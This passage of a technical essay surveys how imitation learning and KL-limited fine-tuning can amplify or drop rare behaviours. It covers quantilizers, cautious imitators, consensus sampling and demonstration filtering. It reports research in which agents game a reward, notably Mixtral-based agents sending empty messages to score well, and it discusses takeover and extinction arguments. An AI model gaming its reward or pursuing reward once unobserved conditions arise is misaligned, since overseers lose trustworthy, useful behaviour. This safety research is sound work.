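They then trained the students on text the students had generated. After 42 steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rates by 13 to 23 percentage points, while reverse KL had raised them by less than 0.05 points. Reverse KL gives weak gradients for tokens that the student rarely uses, which is consistent with this result. To confirm the cause, the researchers increased the reverse-KL gradient to the size of the forward-KL gradient, but only at the point where the student chose whether to end the list. The student then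 learned the error in every run.

Reverse KL delays such errors but doesn't always prevent them. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen student for five times as long, three of eight runs acquired the error at about the teacher's rate. A Qwen student that already made the error in only 0.11% of its outputs learned it within the original 42 steps. Testing could easily miss the error, because the Qwen students' most likely output stayed correct even when their sampled outputs contained the error as often as the teacher's.

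A student can also pick up a rare behaviour while learning a common one. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen student that often continued past the end of the list but never stopped early. Training with reverse KL corrected the common error but also made the student stop early in 9% of outputs. Tang and Yen found that their teachers' attitudes to harm could pass to students under reverse KL, even when the students wrote all the training text. The Granite student avoided harm in 42.5% of scenarios after training with the harm-avoiding teacher's scores and in 33.4% after training with the harm-accepting teacher's. Reverse KL may therefore slow the transfer of an isolated mistake but give little protection against the transfer of a broad disposition.

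Li and colleagues tested only errors, so they leave open whether reverse KL also delays rare good behaviours, although the gradient formula applies equally to errors and good behaviours.

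## How far a rare event's probability can move, and methods that limit it

Engineers often try to stop a model from drifting during training by limiting its average KL divergence from a trusted model. Even when this average is small, a rare event's probability can change a lot, and a short derivation shows exactly how much.

### Merging all outcomes into two

Suppose that some event, such as a reply that leads to a disaster, has total probability P under the demonstrator and Q under the imitator. The event may cover many outcomes, but we can merge them all into "event" and merge everything else into "no event". The reverse KL over all outcomes then splits into three parts:

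reverse KL = [ Q log(Q/P) + (1 − Q) log((1 − Q)/(1 − P)) ] + Q · (KL inside the event) + (1 − Q) · (KL outside it).

The last two parts compare how the policies divide their probability among outcomes inside the event and among outcomes outside it. Neither can be negative, so the part in square brackets can't exceed the total. The two are equal when the imitator multiplies the demonstrator's probabilities by one factor for every outcome in the event and by another for every other outcome, so an imitator can reach the limit. The same argument works for forward KL with P and Q swapped.

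If the disaster has a one-in-a-million chance under the demonstrator and the reverse KL is 0.1 nats, Q can be as high as about 1.2%, because

0.0119 log(0.0119/0.000001) + 0.9881 log(0.9881/0.999999) ≈ 0.1.

The disaster has become nearly 12,000 times as likely. Now suppose that a teacher carefully refuses 1% of a certain kind of request, and the forward KL is 0.1 nats. The student's refusal rate can fall to about two in ten million:

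0.01 log(0.01/0.00000017) + 0.99 log(0.99/0.99999983) ≈ 0.1.

These are the favourable cases, since reverse KL is supposed to discourage new actions and forward KL to discourage dropping old ones. The next table includes the other combinations.

| Divergence limited to 0.1 | Highest chance of a one-in-a-million disaster | Lowest rate of a 1% refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 0 |
| Forward KL | 9.5% | 0.000017% |
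| Total variation | 10% | 0 |

A small average divergence therefore doesn't ensure that the imitator preserves either kind of rare behaviour. To keep the disaster's probability below one in 100,000, engineers would have to limit reverse KL to about 0.000014 nats, roughly 7,000 times less.

A more careful demonstrator hardly helps. A disaster with a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator can still reach 0.68% within 0.1 nats of reverse KL. Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that, with a fixed budget, the highest probability a rare action can reach shrinks only in proportion to 1/log(1/P), where P is the action's probability under the demonstrator. The chi-squared divergence, which averages (q/p − 1)² over the demonstrator's actions, is much stricter because it makes that maximum shrink in proportion to the square root of P. A chi-squared budget of 0.1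 would limit the one-in-a-million disaster to 0.03% and the one-in-a-billion disaster to 0.001%.

Engineers usually estimate a divergence from samples, which may not include the rare event. A batch of 1,000 outputs from the demonstrator has a 99.9% chance of containing no instance of a one-in-a-million event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) reports a failure of this kind, in which a forward-KL penalty estimated from a base model's outputs did not control how a trained model spread its probability within a rare event.

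### Limiting the probability ratio

Engineers can limit the ratio q/p directly instead of its average logarithm. If no outcome becomes more than 10 times as likely, no event does either, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes. The probability of a one-in-a-million disaster can then rise to at most one in 100,000.

Researchers have used such limits to prevent copyright violations, where the event is reproducing a protected work and the trusted model never saw that work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) defines the *maximum KL divergence* as the logarithm of the largest ratio between the model's probability of an output and the trusted model's. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) proves a similar limit for ordinary KL, but only if the log ratio is nearly always close to its average. The limit also has to allow for the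 probability of exceptions, and a rare disaster could consist entirely of those exceptions.

A *quantilizer* is an agent with a built-in limit on the ratio. Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016, and Carey (2019) extended the theory and tested it in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The agent ranks the demonstrator's actions by a score, then samples from the best fraction f of them in the demonstrator's proportions. If the demonstrator takes an action with probability p(a), the agent takes it with probability p(a)/f if it is inside that fraction and never takes it otherwise, so no action becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was for the demonstrator. With f = 1 the agent imitates the demonstrator, and as f approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring action that the demonstrator ever takes.

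Quantilizing limits the damage from a faulty score. If the demonstrator's actions cause an average harm of k that the score misses, the quantilizer's actions cause at most k/f on average, because each harmful action is at most 1/f times as common. The limit applies to whatever the agent ranks, so it is weaker for a complete run if the agent ranks each step separately. With f = 0.1 at each of six steps, a run could become a million times as likely.

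A quantilizer does not guarantee a minimum rate of good behaviours. If the score counts the requests a model answers, every refusal ranks last, and a quantilizer with f = 0.1 completely removes the teacher's 1% of refusals. A score that rewards refusals would instead raise their rate to 10%. The guarantee on overall performance also holds only if there is a limit on how much good the score omits. Carey shows that when the omitted benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

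The coverage condition that Wagenmaker and colleagues use, q(a) ≥ γ · p(a), limits how far the imitator's probability of an action, q(a), can fall below the demonstrator's, p(a). With γ = 0.5, a refusal that the demonstrator gives 1% of the time could not fall below 0.5%. But if the condition applied to every action, the imitator would also skip checks at least half as often as the driver.

Carey compared quantilizers with plain imitators and reward maximisers on three control tasks with deliberately misleading scores. In the hopping task, a simulated one-legged robot earned its score by leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop forward without falling. The maximisers exploited the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the real aim. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizers did clearly better only on the hopping task with f = 0.01. They did somewhat worse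 on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the agent samples from the demonstrator's true distribution, but these agents had to learn that distribution from 380 to 3,835 recordings.

### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents an imitator that allows for its own uncertainty about the demonstrator. It gives each model in a collection of possible models of the demonstrator a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it keeps only the plausible models, which are those whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models that are at least as likely. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to that action. These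 minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

Suppose two models of the driver are plausible, one in which the driver skips 1% of checks and one in which the driver skips 5%. The car skips the check 1% of the time, does it 95% of the time, and hands over to the driver the other 4% of the time. If the driver really skips 1% of checks, the check is skipped in 1% + 4% × 1%, or 1.04%, of lane changes.

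Let h be the probability that the imitator asks for help. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, an action's minimum probability across those models can't exceed the demonstrator's probability, p(a), so the action's total probability is at most (1 + h) · p(a). The minimums fall short of the demonstrator's probabilities by h in total, so the action's total probability is also at least p(a) − h. Once the imitator asks for help less than 0.1% of the time, the probability of a 1% refusal can't fall below 0.9%. Unlike a quantilizer, the imitator has a lower bound as well as an upper one, but it also ends up skipping checks as often as the driver does.

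Small excesses can add up over a long run. The main theorem addresses this in a world that never resets, where one mistake can change everything afterwards. It shows that if an event would be extremely unlikely over a given number of steps with the demonstrator acting throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, even though the imitator starts out knowing nothing. The limit on the imitator's probability goes to zero as the demonstrator's probability does, but very slowly. A companion theorem shows that the expected sum of h³ over all future steps is finite, so requests for help become rarer over time.

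The main theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator's true policy is one of the models in the collection. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic.
- Engineers set α well below the true model's prior weight w, which they have to estimate. The true model then always stays plausible with probability at least 1 − α/w, and the theorem covers only those cases.
- The world and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever took it.

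In a small simulation, the demonstrator was a travel agent choosing restaurant features for three clients, who left if their recommendations clearly came from the wrong distribution. The imitator considered about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, on about 4% of client requests, and no client left.

The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. If the half-million models start with equal weight, the theorem guarantees that the imitator's probability of an event is below 100% only when the demonstrator's probability is under about e^(−6×10^19). The theorem is therefore evidence that such protection is possible, but it doesn't give a usable safety margin. Computation is another obstacle, because the imitator has to keep a weight for every model in its collection. This was feasible for restaurant preferences, but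 nobody can do it exactly for a collection broad enough to include a realistic model of a person.

Some assumption about the demonstrator is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an agent either asks its mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that an agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, an agent using their algorithm can become nearly as safe as the mentor while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) has the same goal and measures safety as the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step.

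### Staying close to a learned imitator

Nobody knows a human demonstrator's exact probabilities, so engineers can't directly limit a model's divergence from the demonstrator. Developers of language models have usually trained an imitator on human text, then trained it further with rewards while limiting its reverse KL divergence from the original imitator. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a model can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people it imitates.

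KL divergences don't combine like ordinary distances. Suppose a driver never stops astride the line, but an imitator does so 1% of the time. The forward KL between driver and imitator is only 0.01 nats. A new agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite reverse KL from the driver. If rewards favour stopping astride the line, an agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 0.1 nats can do so 8% of the time.

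A careful imitator can't avoid giving some probability to things the demonstrator would never do, because its data don't rule them out. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Any model that fits the data has a counterpart that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, then switches to earning as much reward as possible. Past observations can't distinguish the two. If the switch took 20 extra bits to describe, the imitator would give the counterpart about one-millionth of the original model's weight. An agent could then wait for the event and pursue reward indefinitely, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats. A real switch would take more bits to describe, but that number doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrator is.

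More data helps very little. It raises the penalty only by including simple events that had not happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The researchers tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was an automatic sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral without further training played the student and also served as the imitator against which the agent's KL was measured. The researchers limited the agent's total KL to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

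The agents learned to send empty messages. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, rated the untrained model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

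Ten nats of KL divergence is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agents had probably moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, though the researchers couldn't measure this directly. Limits per token can also be misleading. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the average KL per token was lower, but the 10-nat agents were silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often.

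The experiment shows an agent amplifying a behaviour to which its imitator gave a low but nonzero probability. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, since the proof requires the behaviour to be simple because it maximises reward, and silence is simple for other reasons.

The proposed remedy is to measure KL from the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. If the true model is plausible, the cautious imitator's probability c(a) is never higher than the demonstrator's p(a). Every ratio q(a)/c(a) is then at least as large as q(a)/p(a), so

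reverse KL from the cautious imitator ≥ reverse KL from the demonstrator.

An agent that stays within a budget of the cautious imitator also stays within that budget of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never do something, the agent can't do it. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

Limiting KL divergence from the cautious imitator corrects for errors in the imitator, but a small KL budget can still allow a large increase in a rare event's probability. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a budget of 0.1 nats allows the agent a 1.2% chance. The agent also has to be free to stop and ask for help, because there may be no complete policy close to the cautious imitator. Cohen and colleagues didn't test the remedy because they had no practical way to compute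 the cautious imitator for a language model.

### When the reward has extreme errors

A KL budget allows a rare event to become common, but whether training makes it common depends on the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true usefulness plus an error, and examines the case where the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially.

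Suppose a model's outputs earn a reward of at least t with probability 1/t², and the highest rewards are all errors. A reward of 1,000 or more then has a one-in-a-million chance. Outputs in that range earn 2,000 on average, so raising their probability to 1% adds about 20 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original model of 0.08 nats. A reward of a million or more has a one-in-a-trillion chance. Raising that to one in 100,000 also adds about 20, but with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats. By shifting probability to ever more extreme errors, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while being no more useful than the original model.

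This doesn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness. Loosening the KL penalty then raises true usefulness, without limit if usefulness has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their rewards looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But the two models are small by current standards, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness.

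A bounded reward removes the incentive to seek extreme errors. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does this by rewarding a response with the estimated probability that people would prefer it to a reference response, which can't exceed 1. An event that occurs 1.2% of the time can then add at most 0.012 to the average reward, though the bound doesn't limit the harm the event does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead replaces KL with a Rényi divergence that penalises large probability ratios more heavily. Any fixed limit on this divergence keeps the average reward bounded if the reward's tail is lighter than a power law such as 1/t².

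### Practical approximations

The cautious imitator needs a set of plausible models, and an obvious substitute is an *ensemble*, a handful of networks trained separately on the same data. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible step in the right direction but hesitate to endorse it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the networks might all miss the same possibility. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a simulated driving agent that asked for help when its ensemble disagreed. The agent failed to ask before a safety violation, and asked at another point when it was driving correctly. This was one run, chosen to motivate a competing method, but it shows that disagreement between networks doesn't always indicate danger.

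Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the Bayesian approach but make the agent cautious through its beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes it could also receive a very large negative one. After a long period of high rewards, it therefore believes an untried scheme could gain it little and lose it a lot. The proposal is theoretical and applies to reward-seeking agents, and it doesn't limit how far their probabilities can move from a demonstrator's.

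The closest tractable relative of the cautious imitator is *consensus sampling*, which Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed for a group of k models of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The algorithm picks a model at random, draws an output from it, and asks every model for that output's probability. It accepts the output with probability

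(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If the method has accepted no output after R rounds, it returns no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

Suppose two of three models produce a certain harmful output one time in a million, and the third produces it half the time. Sampling from a randomly chosen model would give that output about 17% of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling accepts it in about one round in a million, so it appears in at most four answers in a million if R = 4.

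Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on image generation, with two ordinary sources and one that hid a credit card number in every picture. Over 30 prompts, it never returned a picture with a hidden number. It returned no picture 37% of the time with R = 1, but always returned one with R = 4. With so few prompts, the true rate of harmful pictures could still be as high as 12%. The task was also easy because the bad source gave its own pictures a probability of 1, which made them stand out. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by tracking acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models that appear unsafe for a particular task.

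The main obstacle for language models is that even the outputs of safe ones may overlap very little. Two models can give the same advice in different words, and the probability they share on any exact long text may shrink exponentially with its length, so the algorithm would nearly always decline to answer. The algorithm is better suited to short or tightly constrained answers. It also can't remove a fault that most of the models share. Students distilled from the same teacher would be a poor choice, since they could all have inherited its tendency to delete files.

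Consensus sampling treats rare good behaviours the same way as rare bad ones. If only one of three models ever adds a necessary warning, the two lowest probabilities for any answer with that warning are zero, so the algorithm never gives such an answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because a lone model with an apparently superior answer could also be the malicious one.

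## Separating rare behaviours worth keeping from those worth dropping

Limiting how far an imitator's probabilities can move protects good rare behaviours, such as a careful refusal, as much as bad ones, such as a careless shortcut. A short proof shows that the same is true of any training objective that consists only of an f-divergence.

Suppose a driver takes a second look over the shoulder at 1% of lane changes, skips the blind-spot check at another 1%, and makes one ordinary check at the other 98%. Now swap the names of the second look and the skipped check in both the driver's policy p and the car's policy q. Any f-divergence D_f(p, q) stays the same, because it is a sum over the actions and the swap only changes the order of the terms. The driver's policy also stays the same, because the two actions were equally common. If q′ is the car's policy after the swap, then

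D_f(p, q′) = D_f(p, q).

A car that keeps the driver's second looks but never skips a check is therefore exactly as far from the driver as one that keeps the skipped checks but never takes a second look. Because f-divergences are convex, a car halfway between the two, which does each action in 0.5% of lane changes, scores at least as well as either. Its reverse KL is 0.0031, compared with 0.01005 for each of the other two.

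The argument depends on the two actions being equally common and equally easy to learn. If skipping a check is the easier movement, a car trained on little data may learn it first. If the second look is more common, the forward KL penalty for losing most of it is larger. But neither preference depends on which action is good. A preference for the good action because it is good has to come from information that the driver's probabilities don't contain.

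### What a mistake in either direction costs

An example with invented numbers shows how valuable that information is. Suppose a teacher refuses the 1% of requests that are dangerous, and each refusal prevents 100 units of harm. The teacher also takes an unsafe shortcut on 0.1% of requests, and each shortcut causes 500 units of harm.

| Student | Harm from missing refusals | Harm from shortcuts | Total per request |
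|---|---|---|---|
| Drops both | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copies both | 0 | 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeps only the refusals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps only the shortcuts | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Copying both behaviours is better than dropping both only if each shortcut causes a loss of less than 1,000. At 2,000, copying both leads to a loss of 2 per request, while dropping both still leads to a loss of 1. Raising the loss per shortcut from 500 to 2,000 therefore changes which student is better but leaves every divergence the same, so the divergence can't be used to choose between them.

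Keeping only the refusals is best however the errors are weighted, but a student may not fully manage it. A student that takes no shortcuts but answers half of the dangerous requests has a loss of 0.5 per request, the same as one that copies both the refusals and the shortcuts.

### Copying everything, one mode or only the good parts

The case for copying faithfully is that the demonstrator's record is evidence of safety. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply this to the most extreme rare event, human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and they think very few people with that control would accept human extinction. A system that gained control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

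Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that such an imitator would be dangerous. One is that "achieve X" is a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would", so the imitator might learn to pursue X by any means. They reply that the imitator's rule has to fit all its data, and a rule that switches from human behaviour to optimal behaviour in a few situations is more complicated than one that doesn't. Another is that a goal-seeking part of the network could imitate people during training and pursue its own ends later. They reply that this part would do nothing useful during training except approve the output of the part that predicts people, so training would probably replace it. They concede that this second reply isn't conclusive.

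The argument applies only to pure imitation. Cohen's work on reward-trained agents showed that further training can amplify behaviours that an imitator is very unlikely to produce.

Commenting on Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader named Matthew objected that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so the record contains no evidence of what people would do with that power. Another reader replied that very few people would want that much power, and that people usually gain power gradually, as a good imitator would. Matthew answered that people gain it gradually because they lack the ability to do it faster. He agrees that imitation is probably safe, but his reason is that he doubts imitators will become so powerful. I think he is right about the lack of evidence.

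Faithful copying also keeps the lapses in the teacher's record. But an exact copy causes the same average harm as the teacher, so engineers can estimate that harm from the record without knowing which behaviours cause it.

Ke and colleagues would instead keep one of the demonstrator's modes and accept the loss of the others. This does surprisingly well in the cost example. Suppose the teacher refuses every dangerous request and only rarely takes shortcuts on ordinary ones. A student that always did what the teacher most often does in each situation would keep the refusals and drop the shortcuts, so its cost would be zero even though nobody had judged any reply. But the same rule would drop the driver's second look, which is rare, and keep the habit of rolling through stop signs, which is common. And a student that couldn't tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones would answer both.

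Copying selectively can handle all these cases if somebody can judge the behaviour accurately, which is difficult when the bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of other replies. Among 100,000 replies, it flags 90 of the 100 shortcuts and 999 acceptable replies. Removing those 999 does little harm if they are spread evenly, because plenty of similar replies remain. But refusals are unusual, and a judge might mistake them for failures. The 999 could then include nearly all of the 1,000 refusals, leaving the student with almost no examples of how to handle a dangerous request. Even an accurate judge can miss a broad habit that shows in no single reply, such as the file-deleting tendency that students learned from harmless plans.

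### Filtering demonstrations

The simplest way to copy selectively is to remove bad demonstrations before training. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) filters them by physical damage. Its simulator gives each object 100 health points and subtracts some when a force, temperature or amount of liquid exceeds the object's threshold. People demonstrated five household tasks, such as lifting an egg and wiping a countertop, and the researchers removed every recording in which an object's health fell below 95.

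Without filtering, the wiping policy finished the task every time, but safely only 35% of the time. Filtering substantially raised the rate of safe completion across the five tasks. On a real robot arm, a policy trained on filtered recordings behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for an unfiltered policy. This comparison probably overstates the effect of filtering, because some of the filtered recordings came from operators who could see the objects' health as they worked, while the unfiltered policy learned only from operators who couldn't.

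Each real-robot figure comes from 20 trials, which is enough to detect a fall from 75% to 15% but not to measure how often a rare lapse occurs. A policy that completed 20 trials without an unsafe action could still, at 95% confidence, act unsafely in as many as 14% of trials. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without an unsafe action.

The method needs a damage signal, with thresholds that people set for each object. It also misses dangerous actions that usually turn out well. If one in 10,000 skipped blind-spot checks causes a crash, a dataset with 1,000 skipped checks has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case a damage filter would keep all 1,000.

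*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) filters demonstrations by what the robot can repeat reliably. The method trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it, and trains a classifier to tell its successful runs from its failures. It then discards the demonstrations that look more like failures and retrains the policy on the rest. This raised average success from 80% to 94% in a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, and by 15 to 40 percentage points on four real tasks. When the robot had to pick up a strawberry, the filter tended to discard demonstrations that approached it from above, a strategy people might not have recognised as unreliable.

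This filter needs only a record of which runs succeeded, but it can discard a good strategy for being rare. Chen and colleagues note that a policy may perform a strategy badly because the data contain too few examples of it. The classifier would then associate that strategy with failure. They also warn that filtering may narrow the range of situations the policy can handle, and recommend filtering only in the final stage of training. Because the classifier learns from task success, its training gives it no basis for rejecting a shortcut that reliably finishes the task.

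Some filters save effort by scoring the recordings without running the robot. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) reports that filtering improved success by more than 10% on one simulated task, compared with training on everything. But with a crude score, a good demonstration can rate poorly just because its situation was rare. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the length of the robot's path depends heavily on where the object and goal are. A filter that kept the shortest paths would remove good demonstrations of reaching for distant objects.

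### Weighting by quality and learning from bad examples

Weighting demonstrations is a gentler form of filtering. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes several sources of weights, including confidence scores that people give to some demonstrations, rankings from worst to best, and estimates of whether the robot can physically perform the movement.

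Another common choice is to weight each recorded action by e^A, where A is its *advantage*, an estimate of how much more future reward it brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. If a shortcut has a probability of 0.1% and an advantage of −5, and the other actions have an advantage of about zero, weighting lowers the shortcut's target probability to about one in 150,000. But if the reward includes the time the shortcut saves but not its risk, its advantage might be +2, and weighting would raise its target probability to 0.73%.

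In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested what to do with recordings of failure. They trained simulated robots to cross cluttered rooms, using data in which 10% of the samples came from runs that ended in a collision. Three of their four methods used offline reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns from recordings and a reward without further practice.

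| Training method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successful runs | 13.1% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on successful runs | 12.3% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on all runs | 14.8% |
| Offline reinforcement learning, with collisions used only to estimate rewards | 10.9% |

With the last method, the robot learned from collisions which situations were dangerous, but copied actions only from successful runs. Filtering out the collisions would have discarded this information. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the method beat training on successes alone by 1.4 percentage points, while each method's results typically varied by 2 or 3 points.

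Bad examples can also help when most of the data have no labels. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, start with a few trajectories that somebody has marked as unsafe, such as recordings of drivers running red lights, and many unmarked ones that range from safe to unsafe. A network learns to assign each action a cost, so that marked trajectories tend to cost more in total than unmarked ones. The policy then minimises

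behaviour-cloning loss + α × expected future cost,

where α rises if the policy's actions look more costly than the recorded ones. An earlier method by the same researchers, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, also learns which individual actions are risky from labels on whole trajectories.

On six simulated tasks, plain behaviour cloning earned high rewards but also copied the unsafe behaviour. OSIL was generally safer than three methods that weight the recorded actions, and came close to a method that knew the true costs. All the methods did worse when Burnwal and colleagues cut the marked trajectories from 50 to 5, since fewer examples cover fewer kinds of unsafe behaviour.

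These tests measured the average cost of all runs and of the worst 20%. Neither average would reveal much about a lapse that occurred in one run in 1,000, because such runs would make up at most 0.5% of even the worst 20%.

### Explicit rules

Engineers who already know what the imitator should do can write it down as rules. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) turned parts of the UK Highway Code into checks on speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Their model first copied expert driving in a simulator. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for passing the checks that applied and penalised it for departing from the expert's action. The best version passed 97.6% of the checks, up from 92.9% after imitation alone, and the researchers observed no failures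 to give way.

The tests used recorded scenes, so the model never had to deal with the results of its own driving. The same checks supplied both the reward and the test score, and they relied on a second model to describe each scene. If that second model missed a pedestrian, the checks might not apply the rule about giving way.

The penalty for departing from the expert can also outweigh the reward for following a rule. When all three checks apply, passing one more of them adds about 0.68 to the reward. If the expert has the throttle fully open, closing it completely lowers the reward by 1. Copying an expert who broke the speed rule could therefore earn more reward than following the rule.

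A rule also helps only if the imitator can tell when it applies. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) observes that a recorded trajectory doesn't explicitly identify the traffic light or stop line that made an action correct. It therefore trains the driving model to predict the state of both, using labels from the car's perception system.

Learning the rules from good demonstrations still requires added information. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) notes that a system trained only to give good driving a high score could give everything a high score. It might learn, for example, to accept any car that is either in its lane or at a safe distance from others. The proposed remedy includes gradually tightening the rules during training.

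Engineers can also block bad actions by enforcing a rule while the robot is running. *VLPSA* (2026) describes a filter that changes a learned policy's movements to prevent collisions. On one set of simulated tasks, the filter lowered the overall success rate but nearly doubled the rate of safe success. Some failures were unnecessary, particularly when the robot was holding an object and needed to plan a long route around an obstacle. This kind of filter can't restore a good behaviour that the policy never learned.

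### Carefulness as a sign of danger

Damage filters work only when damage has occurred, and rules cover only the dangers that somebody anticipated. *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) proposes using the care people take when they think a disaster is possible. It applies this idea to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a demonstrator's behaviour. Someone who always walks around a hole might be avoiding a twisted ankle or a fatal fall, and the route alone may not show which.

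They tested the idea in a game on a four-by-six grid with a cliff along one edge. Moves sometimes go in a random direction, but the player can make this less likely by taking more care. At care level c, a move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and the player incurs a penalty proportional to c.

A simplified version shows why this reveals how bad a fall would be. If each level of care costs 1 and a stray move always causes a loss of L, the player's expected cost is

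c + L · 2^(−c).

Another level of care is worthwhile if it saves more than 1. The best level is 4 for a loss of 20, 8 for 500 and 9 for 1,000. Doubling the loss raises the best level by one, so an observer can estimate the loss from the player's care even if the player never falls.

A standard method that didn't model carefulness learned from 10,000 simulated runs that the cliff was bad, but it greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. Hanslope and Aitchison's method, which modelled 14 levels of care, recovered the severity of the penalty from 100 simulated runs. A variant did so from 10 runs played by one of the researchers, although its estimates varied considerably. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the standard method used a different algorithm and a version of the game without random moves.

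The players also indicated their level of care directly, by holding down a key for longer. A real system would have to infer it from something like speed, and people slow down for other reasons, such as tiredness or confusion. Carefulness also depends on what the demonstrator believes about a danger, and that belief may be wrong. If a driver checks the blind spot at 99% of lane changes, that is some evidence that the other 1% are lapses, but by the same reasoning, drivers who nearly always roll through stop signs would be evidence that stopping doesn't matter.
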